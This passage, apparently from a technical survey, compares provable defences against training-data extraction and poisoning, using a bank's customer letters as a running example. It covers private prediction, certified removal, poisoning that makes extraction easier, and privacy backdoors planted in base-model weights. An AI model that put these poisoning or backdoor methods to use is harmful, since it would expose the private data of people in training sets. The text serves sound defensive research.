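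On a dataset of mathematical abstracts, k was at most 11.6 for 99% of prompts with CP-Δ, 0.98 with CP-Δr and 0.004 with SCP-Δr. These figures measure different things. CP-Δ's k limits a token's probability, and e^11.6 is about 110,000. For the other two methods, k limits the relative probability, and the limit on the probability itself is

r(y)/q(y) ≤ (t_r/t_q) · e^k,

where r is the combined model, q is the model that did not see the secret, and t_r and t_q are their typical probabilities. So a k of 0.004 does not mean that a memorised token can become only 0.4% more likely.

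If the typical probabilities were equal, the worst-case k of 0.025 per token would add up to 1.25 over 50 tokens, so the passage could become at most 3.5 times as likely. This would be a far stronger guarantee than CP-Δ gives.

### What attackers still extracted

Segal and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of seven-billion-parameter models on 3,000 examples each. In most tests they made 50 passes through the data to encourage memorisation. One dataset paired invented names with random ten-digit IDs. The attacker entered a name, asked for the next digit, added the answer to the prompt and repeated this:

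| Method | Complete IDs extracted | Average digits extracted | Next-token accuracy on new abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unprotected model | 73% | 7.4 | 47% |
| CP-Δ | 15% | 2.4 | 50% |
| CP-Δr | 6% | 1.9 | 50% |
| SCP-Δr | under 0.1% | 0.43 | 50% |

SCP-Δr came close to the 0.12 digits that the attacker would get from a model that had never seen the IDs. Its accuracy on new stories and computer code was at least as high as the unprotected model's. However, the unprotected model had trained on only half of the data, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy the bank would lose relative to a single model trained on all of it. The system must also run three models for every token.

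Some memorisation remained. When the attacker supplied the opening of an abstract from the training data, SCP-Δr produced the correct next token 46% of the time. The unprotected model did so 84% of the time on training abstracts and 38% of the time on abstracts it had not seen.

The results on IDs also show that a small k can be misleading. A variant of SCP-Δr replaced the base model with one fixed set of scores, averaged over many prompts. On the three text datasets its k was almost as small, at most 0.008 for 99% of prompts. Yet attackers extracted 5% of the IDs in full from it. The fixed scores give digits a low probability even where a digit must come next, so the ten tokens left unsmoothed often included the digits the attackers wanted.

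### Three assumptions behind SCP-Δr

The proof requires each secret to be in only one half of the data. If the bank assigned letters to the halves at random, an account number that a customer had put in ten letters would have only a 0.2% chance of being in just one half. If both models give the next digit a probability of 0.91, so does the combined model. The models agree perfectly, so k is zero and the bank gets no warning. Grouping letters by customer would help with account numbers but not with the shared door code. Splitting the data into more parts could also help, since a secret in m records must be missing from at least one of m + 1 parts, but each model would then have less data.

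The guarantee also depends on the ratio t_r/t_q, which the proof does not limit. Suppose the model that saw the secret gives the secret token a probability of 0.91, the other model gives 0.91 to a different token, and both spread the rest evenly over 32,000 tokens. The combined model then makes all tokens about equally likely. Although k is only about 0.0004, the secret token is 11 times as likely as in the model that never saw the secret. This does little harm, because the token's probability is still only 3 in 100,000 and nearly every other token has risen by the same factor. Segal and colleagues expect t_r/t_q to be small for most prompts and support this with measurements.

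To cover a stronger attacker, Segal and colleagues compare the protected model with a reference model built the same way but without the target texts. They bound the likelihood ratio, which is a token's probability under the protected model divided by its probability under the reference model. For tokens that smoothing has replaced in the relevant models, this ratio is at most 1.053 times another ratio of typical probabilities. Thresholding the likelihood ratio is the best possible membership test under certain assumptions, such as that the candidates are independent draws from the same data. They argue that the ratio also limits what a generated token can reveal in an extraction attack.

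This argument is weaker if the attacker sees exact probabilities, as their definition of the attack allows. If the reference differed from the protected model only in the secret, a rise from 10% to 10.04% could be enough to identify the right digit. Random variation between training runs may hide such a small change, but the proof does not show that it does. The experiments do not show this either, because none of the attacks used a reference model.

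### Protecting users who would not have copied

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with a model, including any number of prompts. It uses a hypothetical clean room, where the user works with a model trained without a certain text or anything derived from it. The user is β-blameless if, whichever text is left out, their chance of closely copying it is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected text when using the real model. An attacker who knows nothing about the bank's letters would also have a small β, so the definition can apply to extraction.

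The only method he proves to be clean is differentially private training on a "golden" dataset, in which each protected text has influenced at most one record. If N protected texts have influenced the data, the guarantee is

κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ.

With ε = 2, 10,000 letters and a negligible δ, keeping κ at 1% requires a β of about one in seven million. In Cohen's example, someone accepts a 10% risk with ε = 5 and 200,000 works, and Cohen says β must be about one in a million. His formula gives about three in a billion, so the example seems to leave out the factor e^ε.

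He considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and one large enough to train a foundation model hopeless. Nobody can check whether a user is blameless. Clean-room protection repairs the main flaws of near access-freeness, but for now the bank would still have to train privately to achieve it.

### Noisy votes, removal and very little feedback

The bank has other ways to limit extraction without DP-SGD, with quite different guarantees:

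| Method | What it limits | If the model file leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prediction | Each letter's influence on the answers | No protection for the voting models | Many models, and some privacy lost with every answer |
| Certified removal | What remains of a deleted letter | The new file is covered, old copies are not | Retraining, or restrictions on the type of model |
| Tuning by comparison | Total information taken from the letters | Still protected | A run over all the data for each bit learned |

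Private prediction adds noise to the answers. In PATE, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017, models trained on separate shards vote on a label, and the system adds noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. As in the earlier shard votes, one letter can change at most one vote, which changes two counts by 1 each. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 20, each answer has an ε of at most 2/20 = 0.1.

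With 70 votes for "complaint" and 20 for "change of address", this noise would put the wrong label ahead about 9% of the time. With 500 models split in the same proportions, the wrong label would win less than once in 50,000 votes, but each model would have only a fifth as much data. If the ε values are simply added, 20 answers have a total ε of 2, and a 200-token reply has a total of 20. Versions for text often mix the private models' probabilities with those of a public model, which reduces the letters' influence on each token.

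PATE uses the noisy votes to label public examples, then trains a new "student" model on them. The student can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss, and the guarantee covers its weights too. This could suit the bank's sorting model if the bank can find similar letters that are not private.

Certified removal removes a letter's influence after training. It guarantees that the updated model's distribution is within (ε, δ) of that of a model retrained without the letter, so the earlier extraction bound, e^ε · p + δ, applies to that letter. Retraining from scratch without the letter achieves this with ε and δ both zero. If the bank uses 100 shard models, it needs to retrain only the one trained on the letter. Linear models can be corrected with less computation than retraining, but the guarantee is much harder to prove for such corrections to deep networks.

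Removing a letter does not protect the letters that stay in the training set. It also can't take back text that the old model has already revealed, and someone who kept the old model could compare it with the new one to learn about the deleted letter. Removal is useful when a customer asks the bank to delete a letter, but it does not prevent extraction in general.

The third method limits how much the model can learn in total. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents BBoxER, which repeatedly proposes a small change to a finished model, compares versions on the whole dataset, and records only which did better. If each comparison has two possible results, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b final models. After 150 comparisons, the model can gain at most 150 bits of information from the data, or less than 19 bytes.

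From this, Labiad and colleagues conclude that BBoxER is not vulnerable to extraction, but their definition of vulnerability is narrow. A method counts as vulnerable only if an attacker can always tell which of n possible datasets it used, which is impossible when n exceeds 2^b. A method that leaked one card number from every dataset could therefore still count as not vulnerable.

Counting the possible models gives a more useful limit. With b comparisons there are 2^b possible models, so seeing the final one can multiply the chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^b. If a long passage has 500 bits of min-entropy, an attacker has a negligible chance of guessing it after 150 comparisons. But a 16-digit card number has only about 50 bits, so the limit would allow an attacker to learn three of them. In practice, one letter will rarely change a comparison over the whole dataset. The paper bounds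 the chance that m altered examples out of s change the final model by b(2m + 1)/√(2πs), assuming that the examples vote independently. For 150 comparisons on its dataset of 7,473 maths problems, the bound exceeds 100% even for a single altered example.

The model can still learn something useful from so little feedback. On new problems of the same kind, 150 comparisons raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B-instruct from 80.0% to 82.9%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 77.3% to 77.8%. In a separate test, Labiad and colleagues measured how well a membership attack could rank training examples above others, where a score of 0.5 is chance. The attack scored 0.505 against BBoxER after 1,200 comparisons, and 0.608 against ordinary fine-tuning with a similar gain in accuracy. Longer fine-tuning improved accuracy about twice as much but raised the attack's score to 0.797. The low score against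 BBoxER is encouraging, but the test did not try to extract any text.

BBoxER needs little memory because it does not calculate gradients, but every comparison requires running the model on the whole dataset. For a million letters, 150 comparisons would take about 150 million runs.

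## Does a certificate against one attack protect against the other?

If the bank trains with differential privacy to protect its customers' letters, it also limits the effect of hostile letters, because the method bounds the influence of every letter in the training set. The reverse doesn't hold, since a system can have a sound certificate against manipulation and still contain its training data word for word.

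### From privacy to poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, score a trained model with a non-negative number that is lower the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. If the learner is ε-differentially private, changing k training examples can't reduce this score, averaged over the randomness of training, below e^(−kε) times its original value. With ε = 0.1, an attacker must therefore change at least 24 examples to cut the average score to a tenth.

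The same inequality gives a certificate for a classifier. Suppose private training produces a model that labels a certain letter "complaint" with probability 0.99 and "change of address" with probability 0.01. After k insertions or deletions, the first probability is at least 0.99 · e^(−kε) and the second at most 0.01 · e^(kε). "Complaint" is certain to remain the more likely label if

kε < ½ ln 99 ≈ 2.30.

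With ε = 2 this covers one hostile letter, and with ε = 0.1 it covers 22.

The rule is too cautious. The probability of any label other than "complaint" starts at 1%, so k changes can raise it to at most 1% · e^(kε). The prediction stays "complaint" as long as this bound is below one half, which requires kε < ln 50, or about 3.91. The certificate for ε = 0.1 rises from 22 changes to 39, while the one for ε = 2 still covers a single change. The condition that Saxena and colleagues use for joint backdoor certificates gives the same result when δ is zero and there is no trigger.

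DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which weakens the protection. With pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, no number of hostile letters can bring the probability of "complaint" down to exactly zero. The bound that Ma and colleagues prove for δ above zero reaches zero at 93 changes when ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) used the specific noise of DP-SGD to get certificates they describe as more than twice as large as earlier ones. Saxena and colleagues found an error in this paper that makes the certificates too large, so the claimed improvement is unreliable.

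Privacy-based certificates have two advantages over shard votes. They count privacy units, so if the guarantee is per customer, an attacker who sends 500 letters from one account has made only one change. They also cover free text without needing a list of harmful replies. Suppose a model trained on clean letters would answer a certain prompt with fraudulent payment details once in a million attempts. With VaultGemma's ε and δ, the earlier table for repeated codes also applies here if we count hostile letters instead of copies. Seven hostile letters are enough to leave no useful limit on how often the model gives that answer.

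### A vote over training runs

The 0.99 in the example is a share of training runs, and the certificate guarantees which label would win a vote over many runs. A bank that trains one model and releases it gets a weaker guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and 22 hostile letters, that model could have a 9% chance of giving the wrong label.

The bank also has to establish the 0.99 probability by training repeatedly. Even if every trained model outputs "complaint", the bank needs 688 runs to show with 99.9% confidence that the probability is at least 0.99. Every run uses the same letters, so the privacy losses add up. If each run has an ε of 0.1, the total is 68.8 by simple addition, or about 21 by the strong composition theorem with a δ of one in a million, and both totals are too large to protect an account number.

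Hiding the models and releasing only the winning label may reveal less, but the bank would need a separate proof of that. PATE's argument does not apply because it requires each letter to affect only one vote, and here every model trained on every letter.

Stronger privacy does not always give a larger certificate either. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) studied this in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without pooling their data. Stronger privacy tightened the limit on an attack's overall effect, but it did not necessarily certify predictions against more attackers, because the added noise also made the model less accurate. If the bank halved ε to 0.05 and the probability of "complaint" fell from 0.99 to 0.6, the certificate would shrink from 39 changes to four.

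### A stable vote among models that memorise

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model insensitive to any single example should resist both poisoning and privacy attacks. This is true only if the part the attacker sees is the insensitive part.

Suppose each of the bank's 100 shard models keeps a table of its training letters and, given the opening of one, recites the rest. When the models sort a letter, 70 vote for "complaint" and 20 for "change of address". As before, the result withstands 24 changes, because the certificate depends only on the votes, but anyone who copies the model files gets every training letter.

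An attacker who sees only the winning label learns less. If the answer withstands one change, it would be the same without any given letter, so it doesn't reveal whether that letter was in the data. The bank might therefore answer only when the lead is at least three votes, the smallest lead that withstands a change. But whether the system answers can depend on one letter. If the vote is 51 to 48 with the letter and 50 to 49 without it, the system would answer if the letter was in the data and refuse if it wasn't.

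Randomness solves this problem. For each label, let d be the number of models that would have to change their votes for that label to win. The system picks a label with probability proportional to e^(−εd/2), a standard technique called the exponential mechanism. One letter affects one model, so it changes each d by at most one, which makes the choice ε-differentially private. In the example, d is 0 for "complaint" and about 25 for "change of address". With ε = 0.5, the system would pick "change of address" about 0.2% of the time.

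A large lead therefore makes a vote robust and easy to keep private. But each answer uses up another 0.5 of ε, and the model files still reveal as much as before.

### What an input certificate hides

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its whole training set and gives each input the label of the closest stored example. Suppose the closest example to a letter is a complaint at distance 1, and the closest example with any other label is at distance 4. Moving the input by r changes each distance by at most r, so no change shorter than 1.5 can alter the label. This certificate against manipulation is sound, but it does not prevent an attacker from extracting the training data stored in the model.

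*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses input certificates to protect the input that someone submits to the finished model. If every input within distance R of the real one receives the same label, a person who sees only the label can't tell the real input from its neighbours. When the certificate has error probability α, an attacker choosing between the real input and one neighbour is right with probability at most ½ + α/2, which is 50.5% for α = 0.01.

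The same reasoning applies to a single attribute. In one experiment, a model classified insurance records as high risk or not, and an attacker who knew everything about a person except their age saw a "high risk" label. Without protection, the attacker could narrow the age to a median range of 23.5 years. With the strongest noise, the range widened to 30.0 years, but accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%. For the bank, such noise would hide some details of a customer whose record it looks up, but would not protect the people whose letters trained the model.

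Jin and colleagues also tested model inversion, in which the attacker refines an artificial input over many queries until it resembles a typical training example of some class. Smoothing reduced the attack's success rate on a face classifier from 73% to 21%, with the classifier at 98.4% accuracy. More noise reduced the success rate to 4%. These rates are measurements rather than certified limits. The system used at most 100 noisy copies per query and returned a label even when it could not certify it.

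They report that DP-SGD gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and protection, but they ran it with ε between about 3 million and 115 million. They acknowledge that such values guarantee nothing, so the comparison is weak evidence about private training with a useful ε.

### Poisoning as a step towards extraction

An attacker can also use manipulation to make extraction easier. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, added examples to training sets that conflicted with other people's records. The model then treated the genuine record as an exception and depended on it more, which made its presence easier to detect:

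| Aim of the attack | Hostile examples per target | Result without poisoning | Result with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a CIFAR-10 training image | 8 | 7% detected | 59% detected |
| Infer a person's gender from a model trained on their record | 16 | 1% detected | 30% detected |
| Find a six-digit code in a small GPT-2 model's training text | 64 | 9,018 guesses | 230 guesses |

The detection rates are at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and the guess counts are medians. The last row assumes the attacker could also choose the text that came before the code, which outsiders often can't do.

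Poisoning did the most damage to records that had seemed safe. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to detect, four hostile examples raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. So a leakage test on clean data could give the bank false confidence about a model that it later retrains on hostile letters. Cryptographic protocols that let companies train a model together without showing each other their data do not prevent this attack, because the attacker can follow the protocol and contribute hostile data.

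Differential privacy still holds under poisoning because its definition covers every training set, "including a poisoned one", as Tramèr and colleagues put it. The definition compares training with and without the customer's letter, and the hostile letters are in the data both times. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can detect at most 0.74% of the letters, however many hostile ones the training set contains. For a random six-digit code, a list of 230 guesses has at most a 0.17% chance of including it, compared with about 50% in the experiment. But with ε = 8, the limit on detection is 99.97%, so the guarantee would not rule out any of the measured results.

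Limiting each example's influence without adding noise is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues capped each example's training loss, which weakened the attack on chosen images but had no effect on an attacker who supplied half of the training data and targeted the rest.

The per-letter guarantee also weakens if an attacker tricks a customer into repeating a secret, for example by posing as the bank and persuading them to send the same code in ten letters. A per-customer guarantee would still cover all ten letters.

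### A base model built to capture data

The supplier of a base model can also attack the privacy of the bank's letters. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered the weights of pretrained models so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in them. They recovered dozens of examples from fine-tuned image and text classifiers, including nearly complete sentences. They also designed a version of the attack that lets someone who can only query the finished model determine with certainty whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data.

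In the experiments that recovered training examples, fine-tuning updated all of the model's weights, so it is unclear how well this kind of data capture works with low-rank adaptation. Wen and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, had the more modest aim of making membership inference more precise. Their method also works on models that generate text.

DP-SGD protects the fine-tuning data here as well. Its proof holds for any initial weights that don't depend on the private letters. The supplier can make a letter's gradient as revealing as possible, but clipping and noise still limit how much it reveals.

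However, a tampered model can remove the gap between measured leakage and the proven limit, which developers often count on as a safety margin. When Feng and Tramèr attacked privately trained image classifiers this way, the measured leakage came close to the limit, even though the attacker saw only the final model. The canary audit by Panda and colleagues, by contrast, had found a wide gap. A bank that accepts an ε of 10 because known attacks fall well short of the limit is therefore trusting its supplier not to have tampered with the model.

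The bank must also control the training code and check the model's design. Some networks use batch normalisation, which makes the result for one letter depend on the others in its batch. In these networks, clipping each letter's gradient does not limit that letter's total influence.

### When robust training increases leakage

Training a model to resist altered inputs can make membership inference easier. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six such training methods on image classifiers, including adversarial training and three certified methods. The attacker's advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large as for ordinary models. A likely reason is that robust training fits the model to a neighbourhood around each training example, which gives each example more influence. The result does not extend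 to smoothing that only adds noise at prediction time, since that leaves the weights unchanged.

Poisoning can weaken input certificates. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that shrinks the certified radii for an entire class by making barely visible changes to training images. The certificates remain valid for the poisoned model, but they cover smaller input changes.

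### What a combined defence would have to prove

To cover both manipulation and extraction, the bank would have to prove two statements about the same system:

- For every training set, including a poisoned one, and any initial weights, adding or removing one customer's letters changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε plus δ. The outcome includes every model and answer that an attacker could see.
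- No set of k hostile letters, combined with any permitted change to the input, can cause a harmful action, or the probability of one stays below a stated limit.

Combining sharding with private training can cover a large part of this. Suppose the bank trains each of its 100 shard models with DP-SGD at ε = 2 per letter. Each letter is in only one shard, so the total ε is still 2 even if the bank releases all 100 models. If the bank also draws each shard's random numbers in advance and keeps them secret, a hostile letter still changes only one model. A lead of 50 votes therefore certifies 24 changes, as it does without private training.

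However, the two drawbacks compound each other. Each model trains on only a hundredth of the letters, so by the earlier formula, the noise in its average gradient is about 100 times as large as it would be if the model trained on the whole collection with the same ε and number of steps.

Researchers have built parts of such a defence for smaller models. The joint backdoor certificates cover poisoning and altered inputs, and Abstract Gradient Training by Sosnin and colleagues applies one framework to both poisoning and differential privacy. Jin and colleagues describe DP-CERT, which combines DP-SGD with input smoothing, but leave combining their own method with differential privacy to future work.

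Nobody seems to have published a language model with strong guarantees against both attacks. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee implies some resistance to poisoning, but even one hostile sequence could make a harmful reply up to 7.4 times as likely. The certified tool calls described earlier withstand far more poisoning, but the 500 models behind them have no privacy guarantee. Each of those models learned from only 100 examples, so noise strong enough to hide any one example would probably obscure most of what the model could learn from the rest.
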